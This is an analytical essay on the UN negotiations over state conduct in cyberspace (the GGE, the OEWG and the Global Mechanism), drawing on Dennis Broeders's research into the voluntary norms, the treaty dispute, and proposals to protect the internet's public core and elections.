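# Dennis Broeders on the UN cyber norms talks: the Group of Governmental Experts and the Open-Ended Working Group

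## What the UN talks agreed, and Broeders's place in them

Since 1998 governments have negotiated at the United Nations over how states should behave when they use computer networks for military, intelligence or political purposes. Most of the talks took place in two kinds of forum. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) was a small, closed group of experts nominated by states, and it met in six rounds between 2004 and 2021. The Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) was open to every UN member and ran in two rounds, from 2019 to 2021 and from 2021 to 2025. A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, took over in 2026. In these talks, states have agreed that international law applies to their conduct online and have endorsed eleven voluntary norms, but they have not agreed on a treaty.

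Dennis Broeders, professor of global security and technology at Leiden University, has studied the talks for more than a decade and has given input to both the GGE and the OEWG, according to his university profile, *Dennis Broeders*. He came to the subject at the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the Dutch government. There he wrote the book *The Public Core of the Internet* (2015). *The public core of the internet* (Broeders, 2015), a policy brief, summarises the book's argument that the internet's main protocols and infrastructure are a global public good and that states increasingly interfere with them. Leiden then recruited him to lead the Hague Program for Cyber Norms, as he recalled in the university's *Broeders wants to establish a centre of excellence for Emerging Technology* (2021).

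The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs paid for the programme from 2017 to 2021, according to Leiden University's *The Hague Program for Cyber Norms*. It then gave 2 million euros for a four-year successor, which Broeders presented in Leiden University's *The Hague Program on International Cyber Security* (2022). The ministry also supported Broeders's article *The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference* (2021), which assessed the two forums while one was still sitting. The Netherlands had an expert in the last GGE and asked the OEWG to adopt language protecting the "public core", which is Broeders's own concept. The ministry's funding matters more for his judgments of how well Dutch proposals fared than for his account of votes and texts, which is easy to check against UN documents. In August 2026 he joined the Dutch national Cyber Security Council, according to CIO Platform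 Netherlands' *Matthijs Zwart and Dennis Broeders Join the Cyber Security Council* (2026).

### Experts, states and the rule of consensus

A GGE met behind closed doors, and outsiders saw only the final report, if there was one. Twenty states had a member in 2014–2015 and 25 in 2019–2021. Officially, members spoke as experts and did not commit their governments. Broeders treats that as a formality, since the experts are invariably diplomats or officials who work on international cybersecurity. For example, Tiirmaa-Klaar (2021), who wrote about the groups' milestones after serving as Estonia's expert in the last one, was also the country's ambassador for cyber diplomacy.

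In an OEWG, representatives of all 193 UN members could speak for their states. Sessions were public and many governments published their written contributions, which gave researchers material that no GGE had offered. Broeders warns against reading too much into this material. Some states hold papers back to keep room for manoeuvre, and during the pandemic the first OEWG moved much of its work into online sessions that the public could not watch. Participation was also mostly limited to governments. Mráz and Filipová (2026), in *Regular Institutional Dialogue*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), note that the vast majority of non-governmental applicants could not take part in the first OEWG's formal sessions.

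The General Assembly can create a forum by majority vote, but both formats could report only by consensus, which in UN practice means that no participant objects to the text. One member out of 25, or one out of 193, could therefore block a report. A government that has reservations can still let a text pass and put them on record. When states adopted the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), they provided for a separate compendium of such statements.

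"Non-binding" has a fairly exact meaning here too. In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), the experts wrote that voluntary norms do not seek to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. The norms express what other states expect, and governments can use them to judge each other's activities and intentions. Disregarding a norm does not in itself break the law, though the same act may well be unlawful on other grounds. The General Assembly later called on all members to be guided by the 2015 report. Broeders thinks the Assembly's adoption of the reports gives them "some normative sway".

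### From Russia's resolution to the eleven norms

Russia put the subject on the UN agenda in 1998 with a draft resolution meant to lead to a treaty. Cristiano and Broeders (2020), in *Cyber Norms and the United Nations*, find this ironic because Moscow then feared "information weapons" above all, and information warfare is arguably what Russia now does best. Most Western states and their partners, the "like-minded" states, did not want a treaty because they considered existing international law sufficient. The GGE was the compromise. The first group ended without a report, but later groups reached consensus in 2010, 2013 and 2015.

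Broeders credits each of these reports with one main step. In 2010 the experts agreed for the first time on what the threats were. In 2013 they agreed that international law applies in cyberspace as it does offline, which opened a long argument over *how* it applies. In 2015 they confirmed that position and added the eleven norms. Broeders takes the 2013 result to mean that no special treaty is needed. That is how the like-minded states read it, but Russia kept calling for a treaty. The experts of the last GGE left the matter open, noting in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) the possibility of additional binding obligations in future, "if appropriate".

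The norms stand in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report, lettered (a) to (k). They differ a good deal in what they ask.

| Kind of norm | What states should do |
|---|---|
| Restraint | Not damage critical infrastructure (f); not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, or use such teams for attacks (k); not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts (c) |
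| Cooperation | Develop measures for stability together (a); exchange information and prosecute terrorist and criminal use (d); answer requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack (h); report vulnerabilities responsibly and share remedies (j) |
| Protection at home | Protect their own critical infrastructure (g); keep supply chains sound and stop malicious tools from spreading (i) |
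| Care and rights | Weigh all relevant information after an incident, including the difficulty of identifying the source (b); respect human rights online, among them privacy and free expression (e) |

Only three of the eleven norms are mainly about what states should refrain from doing. Under the best known of these, 13(f), a state should neither carry out nor knowingly support operations that breach its duties under international law and intentionally damage critical infrastructure or hinder the services it provides to the public. Because of the reference to international law, a government that disputes what the law forbids can also dispute what the norm forbids. The experts did not define critical infrastructure, since each state decides for itself what counts. The 2021 group gave examples, including health care, energy, water, finance, electoral processes and the technical infrastructure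 on which the internet's general availability depends. It added that leaving a sector off the list does not mean condoning attacks on it.

Norm 13(g) asks each state to protect the critical infrastructure under its own jurisdiction, by measures of its own choosing. Some countries host infrastructure that serves a whole region or the world, and the 2021 experts suggested that they encourage cross-border cooperation with its owners and operators. The United States had pressed for norms of this type. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *The 2015 GGE Report* counted the restraint on attacking infrastructure, the protection of emergency teams and the duty to answer requests for help as American successes.

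### Breakdown, and two forums instead of one

The next GGE ended in 2017 without agreeing on a report. Two of its members broke with diplomatic custom and explained the failure in public. The Cuban expert accused Western colleagues of trying to militarise cyberspace, while the American expert accused some participants of retreating from what earlier groups had agreed. Both seem to have been describing the same dispute over how international law, particularly the law of armed conflict, applies to cyber operations. Broeders reads the episode this way, as does Camino Kavanagh, a consultant to that group. Kavanagh wrote in UNIDIR's *The United Nations, Cyberspace and International Peace and Security* (2017) that disagreement over the law largely prevented a report, and traced that disagreement partly to perceived imbalances in states' military and civilian capabilities.

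In late 2018 the General Assembly passed two competing resolutions. The Russian resolution set up the first OEWG, by 119 votes to 46 with 14 abstentions, and the American resolution set up a sixth GGE, by 138 to 12 with 16 abstentions. Going by these totals, reported by Mráz and Filipová, many governments voted for both. Broeders puts the overlap between the two mandates at 90 per cent. Russia presented its forum as the legitimate one because every state could join, and dismissed the GGE as a club. According to Pytlak, the United States and its allies replied that the Russian text quoted selectively from earlier GGE reports, and no compromise emerged.

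Many observers expected the parallel talks to get in each other's way. In *Mutually Assured Diplomacy*, published two months before the new GGE first met, Broeders (2019) predicted more specifically that the two forums would most likely both produce a result or both fail. If one camp wrecked one process, the other camp would probably respond in kind. The title plays on mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine under which neither nuclear power dares to strike because the other can strike back.

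The threat was credible because both groups worked by consensus. Russia had staked its prestige on the OEWG, where the United States or any of its allies could block agreement. The United States had sponsored the GGE, where Russia had a seat as a permanent member of the Security Council and could do the same. Since each side could retaliate, each had a reason not to block the other's group.

That balance depended on both forums being unfinished. On 12 March 2021 the OEWG adopted its report, with two formal sessions of the GGE still to come. Russia then had its result, and the United States could no longer block it. Broeders revised the argument in an article published a month before the GGE's last session. He wrote that sabotage was "a distinct possibility", and that Russia would most likely justify it by saying that a forum of all states had made the expert group superfluous. But Russia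 had already secured a second OEWG for 2021 to 2025, and wrecking the GGE would probably backfire, so the revised argument attributes Russia's restraint to what it stood to lose later.

The GGE reached consensus on 28 May 2021, and its members welcomed the OEWG's report. Broeders had been right about the outcome, but it is less clear how much this supports his explanation. If the forums had been entirely independent and each had had the GGE's earlier success rate of three reports in five attempts, both would have succeeded 36 per cent of the time and both would have failed 16 per cent of the time. Their results would therefore have matched 52 per cent of the time by chance. The same governments also took part in both talks, so a change in relations between them would have pushed both in the same direction even if no government had made a threat.

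A state that gave way in one forum for fear of losing the other would be better evidence. The nearest case in Broeders's article concerns a change to the OEWG report that China wanted. Most like-minded states had opposed the change but accepted it because they did not want to sacrifice consensus. This fits the theory, but they may have wanted the OEWG report for its own sake. Neither side derailed the talks in either forum, so nobody learned whether the other side would have retaliated.

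### The second OEWG and the Global Mechanism

The second OEWG was also contentious from the start. Russia and its co-sponsors had secured it by a vote, 104 to 50 with 20 abstentions in committee, before the first had finished. Delegations could not adopt a programme of work at the opening session because they disagreed over access for companies, researchers and civil society. In 2022 the General Assembly again passed two rival resolutions. France tabled one, which passed by 156 votes to 7 and called for a conference in 2026 to found a permanent "Programme of Action" to put the existing norms into practice. Russia's resolution, which passed by 112 to 52, called on states to settle the question by consensus inside the OEWG.

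States again faced the prospect of two parallel tracks, but this time they avoided it. Mráz and Filipová attribute this partly to the experience of 2019 to 2021, when parallel meetings strained the resources of smaller states. In 2023 delegations agreed to have a single permanent forum, and in 2024 they settled most of its design. They adopted the OEWG's final report on 11 July 2025, and the General Assembly endorsed it that December. The forum's name, "Global Mechanism", was a compromise, since neither camp's proposal had used it.

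The Global Mechanism is a subsidiary body of the General Assembly, open to all member states, and it decides by consensus. It holds one plenary session a year and a review conference every five years. Two "dedicated thematic groups" meet in between, one on specific security challenges and one on capacity-building, which means helping states that lack the skills or institutions to protect their networks. Because these groups meet partly online, their meetings count as informal under UN practice. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* reports Brazil's warning that the groups could produce talk without results unless states agree on how their recommendations reach the plenary. Non-governmental organisations that already have consultative status at the UN can register to attend. Others need accreditation. A single state can hold this up by objecting, but the chair must now consult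 on each objection and report back to all members.

The bargain that Broeders described in 2019 depended on having two forums, because a state that blocked one risked having the other blocked in return. Now there is only one, the Global Mechanism. A state that paralyses it also loses the place where it pursues its own proposals, which may restrain some governments but does little to deter one that is content with deadlock.

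States have spent much of the first year on procedure. At the organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026, Russia, Iran, China and a few others insisted that all states approve the leaders of the thematic groups, while a broad coalition, including the EU and Egypt, wanted the chair to appoint them. By the first plenary, from 20 to 24 July, the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, had confirmed four co-facilitators, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. The calendar of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the thematic groups' first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026.

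## Why Western states, Russia and China want different rules

Governments fought over procedure in the Global Mechanism's first year largely because they disagree about what it should produce. Russia, China and a few partners want it to lead to a binding treaty, while most Western governments want it to put existing law and the eleven norms into practice. In *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime* (2024), Sukumar, Broeders and Kello sort the influential states into three groups. The United States and European countries lead the states that call themselves "like-minded". Russia and China lead a group that the three authors call "other-minded". "Swing states" such as India, Brazil and South Africa align with neither group.

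### Cybersecurity, information security and cyber-sovereignty

Part of the dispute is about what needs protecting. Western governments speak of cybersecurity, by which they mainly mean protecting networks, devices and data. Russia and China speak of information security, which also covers what people read and post. On that view, a foreign news site or a social media campaign can threaten a state even if nobody has broken into a computer. Broeders, Adamson and Creemers (2019), in *A coalition of the unwilling?*, note that both governments also define cybercrime more broadly than Western ones, to include subversion and separatism.

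The matching legal principle is cyber-sovereignty, under which each government has exclusive jurisdiction over its national part of cyberspace, including content as well as cables and servers. In *Back to the territorial state*, Sukumar and Basu (2024) find that the Chinese version combines state control over information with the equality of states, which China presents mainly as a right to be free from interference. China also wants UN bodies to take over work on internet standards and policy that companies, engineers and NGOs now share with governments. Western states invoke sovereignty too, for instance against foreign hackers, but they don't accept that it entitles a government to control what its citizens can see.

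### The case for each position

The like-minded states' best argument is that existing law still applies when technology changes. The UN Charter restricts the use of force whatever the weapon, and a state that commits a wrongful act by computer is still responsible for it. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Ireland's delegate argued in July 2026 that states may have gaps in their shared understanding of the law, but that it is not evident that the law itself has significant gaps. A special treaty might even weaken existing protection, because lawyers give a specific rule precedence over a general one (*lex specialis*), and a government could claim that the treaty permits whatever it leaves out.

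Like-minded states also suspected that a treaty on "information security" would give governments a legal basis for censorship. Sukumar and colleagues add that in the early years the United States considered itself superior in this domain and did not want binding rules to curtail its operations or rule out new offensive capabilities.

That motive strengthens Russia's case for a treaty. If the leading cyber power avoids a treaty to keep its freedom of action, other states have good reason to want one. Russia takes a "positivist" view of law, in which obligations come from explicit rules that states have accepted. Broeders and colleagues conclude that Russia tolerates voluntary norms only as a step towards binding ones. A treaty would also fix the meaning of rules that Western governments now interpret for themselves.

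Russia's own conduct weakens its case for a new treaty. In 2018 the United States, Britain and several allies publicly blamed it for the destructive NotPetya malware, and Broeders and colleagues judge that its cyber operations against Ukraine violated both international law and the GGE's norms. In July 2026 France's delegate complained that the keenest advocates of a new treaty were violating existing law. Russia's record is a good reason to doubt that it would keep a treaty, but a country such as Brazil could still have reason to want one, because it would also bind the United States.

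China objects less to the norms than to their origin. According to Broeders and colleagues, it could accept most of them in principle but sees them as a largely American project, meant as an alternative to the binding rules that China and Russia had proposed. It will feel bound only by rules that it has helped to write and that bind the United States equally. That is a reasonable demand for reciprocity, but the three authors doubt that either Russia or China wants equality for everyone, because both think making international law is a job for great powers. The authors quote the Chinese foreign minister's remark in 2010 that "China is a big country and other countries are small countries".

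Swing states benefit from the rivalry because both camps court them, and they can support one camp on one question and the other on the next. Sukumar and colleagues suggest that many governments voted for both a GGE and an OEWG in 2018 because they did not want to upset either side. But a state that keeps changing partners risks losing credibility and finding it harder to form alliances.

### How united are Russia and China?

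*A coalition of the unwilling?* grew out of a May 2019 workshop in The Hague with about a dozen experts on China or Russia, all from Europe and North America. They met under the Chatham House rule, which bars revealing who said what, so readers can't trace a judgment to a particular expert. One of the three authors, Liisi Adamson, had advised Estonia's delegation to the GGE that failed in 2017. The brief cites published sources for much of its factual detail, but its account of what the Chinese and Russian leaderships want is an interpretation by outsiders.

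Broeders and colleagues argue that Russia and China are less united than they look, because China has more to lose from instability. Chinese companies such as Huawei and Alibaba sell abroad and need access to a working global network, whereas Russia has a much smaller stake in the digital economy. Broeders and colleagues see the same difference in the cyber operations attributed to each country. Russian operations often aimed to destabilise Western politics, while Chinese hackers mostly stole intellectual property and business secrets. China made exceptions where its leadership saw core interests at stake, as in the "Great Cannon" attack on GitHub, a code-sharing site that hosted tools for getting round Chinese censorship.

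Russia and China also seem to expect different futures. In the brief's account, Russia wants an order of three great powers with itself as the intermediary, while China foresees two, itself and the United States. By late 2019 there were also practical signs of distance, as China had not given Russia the support it was counting on for its cybercrime initiative and had stayed silent about an agreement on online content that Russian officials had announced.

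Russia and China have since moved closer, at least on cybercrime. Sukumar and Basu examined both governments' proposals in the negotiations on a UN cybercrime convention and found that both sought more state power over data, networks and private companies, and used the talks to seek limits on Western cyber operations. Sukumar and Basu still think the two countries' economic interests differ, but they cite the 2019 brief for this, so their agreement with the brief is not independent support.

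Broeders and colleagues also criticised their own side. They wrote that the like-minded states needed a better argument for refusing a treaty, because the claim that existing law is enough is unconvincing when few governments have explained how they read that law. They named Britain, Estonia, Australia and France as states that had begun to do so.

The like-minded states also disagreed about sovereignty. In 2018 Britain's attorney general treated it as a general principle of international law, not as a rule that a state can break. If sovereignty is a rule, a state may break the law just by tampering with another government's network. Under the British view, the victim has to show a breach of something more specific, such as the ban on coercive intervention. The three authors warned the like-minded states against "cherry-picking" from international law, because their whole case depends on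 that law applying online as it does offline.

Western governments have largely followed the advice to publish. By July 2026 more than 100 states had set out positions on how international law applies, many of them through the European Union or the African Union. But these positions have not settled what the law requires. New Zealand told the July session that states still differ on when a cyber operation becomes coercive. Israel, which firmly opposes a treaty, warned against presuming that rules developed for the physical world apply to cyber operations. Britain listed its public statements on intervention, countermeasures, the use of force and armed conflict, and did not mention sovereignty. Switzerland, speaking for a group of 33 states, put sovereignty and non-intervention at the top of the questions to discuss. The like-minded states have now made their views of the law much clearer,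 but Russia and its partners can still point to the differences among them.

### Why states that want a treaty negotiate voluntary norms

Russia and China have spent two decades in forums that cannot produce a treaty, and Sukumar and colleagues set out to explain why. They call a forum informal if it has neither a founding treaty nor a permanent secretariat, and such a forum can produce only non-binding guidelines. Scholars usually explain informal forums by their low cost and flexibility, which suit a government that wants to avoid commitments. This explains the American position, but not why governments that wanted to bind the United States would use such forums.

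The three authors start with geopolitical rivalry. Russia had accepted the GGE in place of a treaty, and they argue that it stayed because it values any institution in which the United States has to negotiate as one power among several. In this view, the legal form of the result matters less. A former Russian chief negotiator compared the GGE's norms to wine, which people judge by the drink and not by the bottle. China uses the talks to win support for cyber-sovereignty and expects current norms to shape future rules.

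Companies and NGOs also shape the rules. Private firms run much of the internet, and their technical standards and terms of use work as rules whether or not governments sign anything. In 2012 several states proposed to bring internet routing and naming under a binding telecommunications treaty. Technology companies and standards bodies resisted, negotiators weakened almost all the proposals, and most like-minded states still refused to sign the treaty. Insurers have influence too. Lloyd's of London has excluded state-backed cyber operations from its cover, and its market association has had to define them.

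Informal talks also give companies and NGOs a chance to contribute that closed treaty negotiations rarely offer. Microsoft, for example, published its own principles for cyber norms in 2013, while a GGE was meeting. But in 2017 it called for a binding "Digital Geneva Convention", which shows that company involvement does not always favour voluntary rules. Sukumar and colleagues use the episode to show that governments cannot control the firms they rely on.

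Rivalry and private influence may explain why these actors entered informal talks. The authors explain why they stayed by pointing to the wording of the norms, which borrows heavily from international law, as in the norm against damaging critical infrastructure. Like-minded governments favor this wording because it fits their view that international law already applies. Russia and China may not want to affirm that view, but legal language gives the norms more weight and lets the two states invoke the rules that suit them.

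The GGE's habits helped keep the line between norms and law vague. Since 2013, its reports have grouped "norms, rules and principles" under one heading. When some states proposed putting a separate section on international law above that heading in the 2021 reports, Russia and China refused. Negotiators also call the agreed texts the *acquis*, the European Union's term for its accumulated law, and treat them as something nobody should reopen.

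This is the most original part of the argument and has the least direct evidence. Sukumar and colleagues show that the norms sound like law and that both camps could benefit from this. They do not present interviews or drafting records to show that negotiators chose the wording, or stayed in the talks, for that reason. They leave the question of how other bodies came to copy the GGE's style to future research. They also acknowledge that they have no neat explanation for the decision in 2018 to create two overlapping forums, when states seemed to vote for both "simply because they could".

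The cybercrime convention is harder for Sukumar and colleagues to explain. They cite it as proof that informal groups can lead to formal law, since an expert group did preparatory work for it from 2011. But its negotiation involved the same rivals and many of the same companies as the norms talks, so neither rivalry nor corporate influence can explain why only the cybercrime talks produced a binding treaty. The subject probably matters more, because a cybercrime treaty mostly covers how governments pursue criminals, while a treaty on state conduct would restrict their own armed forces and intelligence services.

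Another, simpler explanation is that Russia and China cannot get a treaty now, but can keep the idea on the agenda by staying in the talks, without giving up much. This explanation doesn't depend on a theory about legal wording, and it fits what happened in 2025 and 2026 fairly well.

### The treaty dispute in 2025 and 2026

In the last weeks of the second OEWG, many delegations complained about omissions from the final report. Digital Watch records particular concern that references to international humanitarian law, which limits how parties fight in an armed conflict, had been removed while minority proposals for new binding conventions remained. Cuba objected to such references, arguing in July 2026 that if humanitarian law applied automatically, states could treat a cyberattack as a military attack and respond with force in self-defence. Brazil answered that humanitarian law protects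 civilians whether or not a war is lawful. It added that if recognising this law legitimised cyber warfare, the law's existence would also legitimise the use of force.

The treaty question returned at the Global Mechanism's first meeting in March 2026. Binding Hook's *From launch to delivery, the UN's new cybersecurity mechanism faces old divides* (2026) reports that Russia and Iran wanted to replace a neutral agenda heading, "international law", with wording about gaps in the law and possible binding obligations. The EU refused, and the meeting ended without an agenda. In July delegations adopted a compromise. The item the chair read out to open the legal debate covered gaps in the law and, if appropriate, "possible future elaboration of additional legally binding obligations". Russia and Iran got the subject mentioned, but in wording already used in earlier reports.

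Russia's delegation particularly emphasised binding agreements at that session, according to NAIIS (2026), a Russian information security association that itself wants the forum to move towards a treaty. The United Nations transcript shows that other delegations took a wide range of positions.

| State | Position on new binding rules, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cuba, Venezuela | Necessary |
| Iran | Necessary; states cannot put off the question indefinitely |
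| China | States should conclude a new legal instrument; Russia's draft convention is "a very good basis for discussion" |
| Brazil | Perhaps necessary later; compatible with existing law and voluntary norms |
| Cameroon | Possible if states agree by consensus that existing law falls short, but nobody should presume that it does |
| Kiribati, New Zealand | Not before all states have the capacity to apply existing law |
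| Ireland | Premature |
| South Korea, Israel | Unnecessary |

The division into three groups does not capture the differences among states that oppose a treaty now, some of which reject the idea while others only want to wait. Brazil, a swing state in the 2024 article, joined the Swiss-led statement on existing law but did not rule out a treaty. Kiribati, with about 120,000 people and three delegates in the room, said it did not oppose a treaty but thought other steps should come first. After it had spent three years negotiating the cybercrime convention, it said, its networks at home were "not one day better defended". Iran drew the opposite lesson from the same convention, arguing that states would not have needed to negotiate it if existing law had been enough.

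Sukumar and colleagues were right that informality would last. The Global Mechanism no longer fits their definition neatly, because it is permanent and has UNODA as its secretariat, but it has no founding treaty and the norms remain voluntary. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) concludes that states have moved their disagreement over binding rules into a permanent venue without resolving it. Events do not confirm Sukumar and colleagues' explanation, however. Iran and Cuba argued openly in July that voluntary norms are no substitute for binding rules, which suggests that legal-sounding norms have not satisfied the governments that want a treaty.

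China and Russia seemed closer in these talks than the 2019 brief suggests. China praised Russia's draft and took Russia's side in the dispute over the thematic groups' leaders. Both governments were also wary of NGOs, though Russia went further in public. Of 92 applicants, 50 were kept out of the plenary. Other states blocked or helped to block some of them, but Canada told the opening meeting that Russia alone had made 43 objections, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia replied that the rules allowed this and that the groups it rejected were politicised. China's delegate suggested that governments wanting to hear from NGOs could meet them in another room.

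China and Russia still differ in some ways. In July, China submitted its own position paper, which moved from "cyber sovereignty" to a new principle of "digital sovereignty", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026). China also urged major countries to use cyber technologies with caution during armed conflicts. It named no country, but Russia is a major country at war. These differences don't amount to a split. China's praise for a treaty doesn't refute the claim that it has more to lose from instability, because it risks very little by praising a treaty that is unlikely to come soon. A better test of that claim would be a negotiation in which Russia's demands threatened Chinese companies' access to foreign markets.

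The American position is harder to establish. In March the United States reserved its position on the agenda and left the EU and Canada to oppose the Russian and Iranian wording, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. It also was not in either of the two cross-regional groups, of 33 and 17 states, that called in July for more work on how existing law applies. Neither fact shows that it has become more open to a treaty. Britain was not in either group, and it still argued for working out how existing rules apply. But although Sukumar and colleagues placed the United States at the head of the like-minded states, it left much of the public defence of those states' position to others.

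## Two proposals tested in the talks: protecting the internet's core and protecting elections

While governments argued about a treaty, some also tried to extend the voluntary norms to new subjects. Broeders followed two of these attempts in *The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference and the public core*, which he finished just after the first OEWG adopted its report in March 2021. One proposal would have protected the "public core" of the internet, and the other elections. Both dealt with hostile operations below the legal threshold of an armed attack. Every high-profile cyber operation since 2015 had been of this kind, so Broeders thought it would be disappointing if neither UN forum addressed such operations.

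States that wanted to concentrate on the eleven existing norms resisted new ones. This is probably why the Netherlands presented both proposals as guidance on norm 13(f), the one against damaging critical infrastructure. That made them easier to accept, but it also limited them to acts that already violate international law, because 13(f) covers only those.

### The public core of the internet

Broeders defines the public core in two ways. The first definition lists its parts by layer. The logical layer consists of protocols, such as the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names like "un.org" into numerical addresses. The physical layer includes DNS servers and sea cables, and the organisational layer includes the exchanges where networks connect. Websites and other content are outside the core. Broeders admits that it is unclear where the list should stop. His second definition covers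 the general availability and integrity of the internet's forwarding and naming functions, whatever equipment performs them. This avoids the need for a list, but governments would still have to decide how large a disruption must be to affect "general" availability.

Broeders sees two threats to the internet's core. One is fragmentation, in which governments alter naming or routing so much that the internet no longer works as a single network. Russia planned a "RuNet" that would keep domestic traffic inside its borders, though in 2021 Broeders considered this more a geopolitical gesture than a technical reality. A country's enemies may also press for it to be cut off. *Core concerns* (Broeders and Sukumar, 2024) describes how ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates domain names, refused Ukraine's request, made after the 2022 invasion, to revoke Russian domains such as ".ru".

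The other threat is attack or misuse. In 2016 attackers used a network of hijacked devices to flood Dyn, an American DNS provider, with traffic, disrupting internet services in the United States and parts of Europe. Experts Broeders cites think a determined attack could do much more damage.

A routing error in 2008 showed how easily problems spread. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach, and they mostly accept each other's announcements without checking them. When Pakistan's government ordered YouTube blocked, Pakistan Telecom changed its routing information. Networks abroad adopted the change, and YouTube became inaccessible worldwide. Pakistan only wanted to censor the site at home, not to break up the internet or attack anyone outside the country.

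Broeders's original 2015 version of the norm called for the internet's core to be "safeguarded against intervention by governments". In 2017 the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, whose members came from inside and outside government, proposed that states and non-state actors should not conduct or knowingly allow activity that "intentionally and substantially damages" the core's general availability or integrity.

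The commission's 2017 version also covers non-state actors and activities that a state merely allows, but it restricts far less of what governments do themselves. Pakistan's order would probably have breached the 2015 version because a government interfered with routing, but it would not have breached the 2017 version because Pakistan did not intend the worldwide outage. A spy agency could also quietly reroute foreign traffic without breaching the 2017 version if it did no substantial damage. Broeders explains the change by noting that many states let their militaries and intelligence agencies use the core's protocols for operations, even if they would not approve of large-scale damage. By early 2021, 78 states had signed the Paris Call, a French-led declaration from 2018 that repeats the key words of the 2017 version.

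Some governments reject the idea of a global public good because the internet runs on equipment in some state's territory. Broeders replies that protocols have no territory in any real sense, and that interference at home easily has effects abroad. This shows that other states have a legitimate interest in what a government does to the core, but it doesn't settle who should have authority over the cables and servers, which is what these governments worry about.

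### Election interference and the rule against intervention

The election proposal grew out of Russia's interference in the 2016 US presidential election, which Broeders divides into three operations. In two, Russian hackers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee and from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's campaign. The emails appeared at politically damaging moments, such as just before the vote. In the third, Russians posed as Americans on social media to deepen political divisions.

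Criminal law is poorly suited to this case. The hacking was a crime, but much of the social media campaign was legal apart from the impersonation. Prosecutors could bring charges for computer crime or identity theft, but these seem minor next to interference in a presidential election. They could charge only individuals, such as officers of Russian military intelligence, not the Russian state.

International law applies to states, and many legal scholars see the rule of non-intervention as the best way to deal with election interference. An operation violates the rule only if it concerns a state's *domaine réservé*, the matters it may decide freely, and is coercive. Elections clearly meet the first condition. Coercion is harder to establish, because someone who leaks emails or posts under a false name influences voters without forcing them to do anything.

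Britain and Australia say that a state breaks the rule if it uses cyber operations to "manipulate the electoral system to alter the results" of another state's election. In 2016 Brian Egan, then legal adviser at the US State Department, said the same of an operation that manipulates another country's election results or interferes with its ability to hold an election. Broeders objects that a changed result is hard to measure, let alone prove, because many things influence how people vote.

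His objection works well against applying the rule to leaks and trolling, but it is weaker where hackers tamper with vote counts, since investigators may be able to find the altered records. Egan's wording also covers an operation that stops people from voting, regardless of who would have won. In the British and Australian wording, "to alter the results" could describe the attacker's purpose, in which case a victim would not have to show that the attack succeeded. These positions therefore cover attacks on voting systems much better than attempts to influence voters.

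Some lawyers try to close this gap with the principle of self-determination, the right of a people to choose its own political future. Nicholas Tsagourias uses it to explain why election interference can count as intervention. Jens Ohlin treats it as a collective right that protects elections by itself, so a victim need not show intervention. Broeders thinks this is a strong case.

Such arguments may also appeal to governments that fear foreign criticism. In the OEWG, China proposed that states not use technology to interfere in others' internal affairs and undermine their "political, economic and social stability". Zimbabwe complained of hostile propaganda on social media and distorted reports of election results. A rule against foreign influence broad enough to cover the 2016 trolling could come close to the "information security" that like-minded states reject. A norm protecting only voting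 systems would avoid this problem but would not cover most of what happened in 2016.

### Both proposals in the OEWG drafts

The OEWG's chair, Jürg Lauber of Switzerland, reached consensus partly by separating disputed material from the text that states had to agree on. In the "zero draft" of January 2021, each chapter had a "discussions" section for points without full agreement. He collected these sections in a separate part of the next draft and finally moved them to a Chair's Summary, which did not need consensus. ICT4Peace's *The OEWG Final Report* (2021) finds it unsurprising that states so far apart could agree only after he had divided the text.

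| Text | Internet | Elections |
|---|---|---|
| First pre-draft, 2020 | Proposal to protect the "public core" | Listed threat, plus a proposed norm against disrupting "infrastructure essential to political processes" |
| Revised pre-draft, 2020 | Same proposal | Listed threat and proposed norm |
| Zero draft, January 2021 | "Availability and integrity of the Internet", under discussions; no "public core" | Listed threat only |
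| First draft, 2021 | Similar wording, now in the consensus part | Listed threat only |
| Final report, 12 March 2021 | In both the threats and the norms sections | Listed threat only |

States never agreed on text that used the term "public core". An ICANN paper on the talks quotes a passage from the first pre-draft that presents it as one of several suggestions from states. Brazil, Switzerland, Germany and the EU supported the idea. Civil society groups also wanted the report to mention it, according to comments published by APC, an international network of digital rights organisations.

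China and Britain objected to the concept of a public core. China wanted to keep out ideas that lacked global consensus and gave "public core" as its example. Britain was concerned about the idea that the internet has a public core, but fully supported protecting the internet's general availability.

The United States, Japan and Estonia objected mainly to a related idea in the first pre-draft, which described "supranational" critical information infrastructure as a special category for which all states shared responsibility. The American delegation was unsure what this responsibility would mean, or whether "supranational", "transborder" and "transnational" differed. Estonia pointed out that most such infrastructure lies within national jurisdictions, and Japan feared that unclear concepts would lead states to undervalue their national infrastructure. Broeders and Sukumar add France to the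 objectors and explain that "supranational" suggested an authority above the state.

The final wording is close to what Britain had said it could support, so the compromise may have come from there. But under the consensus rule, China's objection could have been enough to remove the name. The name remained after the first round of comments and was dropped only in the zero draft, so something in the later talks may have led to its removal.

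States gave the internet little prominence in the United Nations' *Report of the Open-ended Working Group* (2021). In the threats section they called malicious activities that affect its general availability or integrity "a real and growing concern". In the norms section they mentioned it in a sentence mainly about protecting health care during the pandemic, with the phrase "along with endeavouring to ensure the general availability and integrity of the Internet". The recommendation that repeats norm 13(f) does not mention the internet.

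The wording had also changed from a prohibition to a promise to try. Broeders had asked governments to leave the core alone, and the commission had asked them not to damage it. The OEWG's members agreed only to "endeavour" to keep the internet available, and a government could claim to be doing that while rerouting other countries' traffic.

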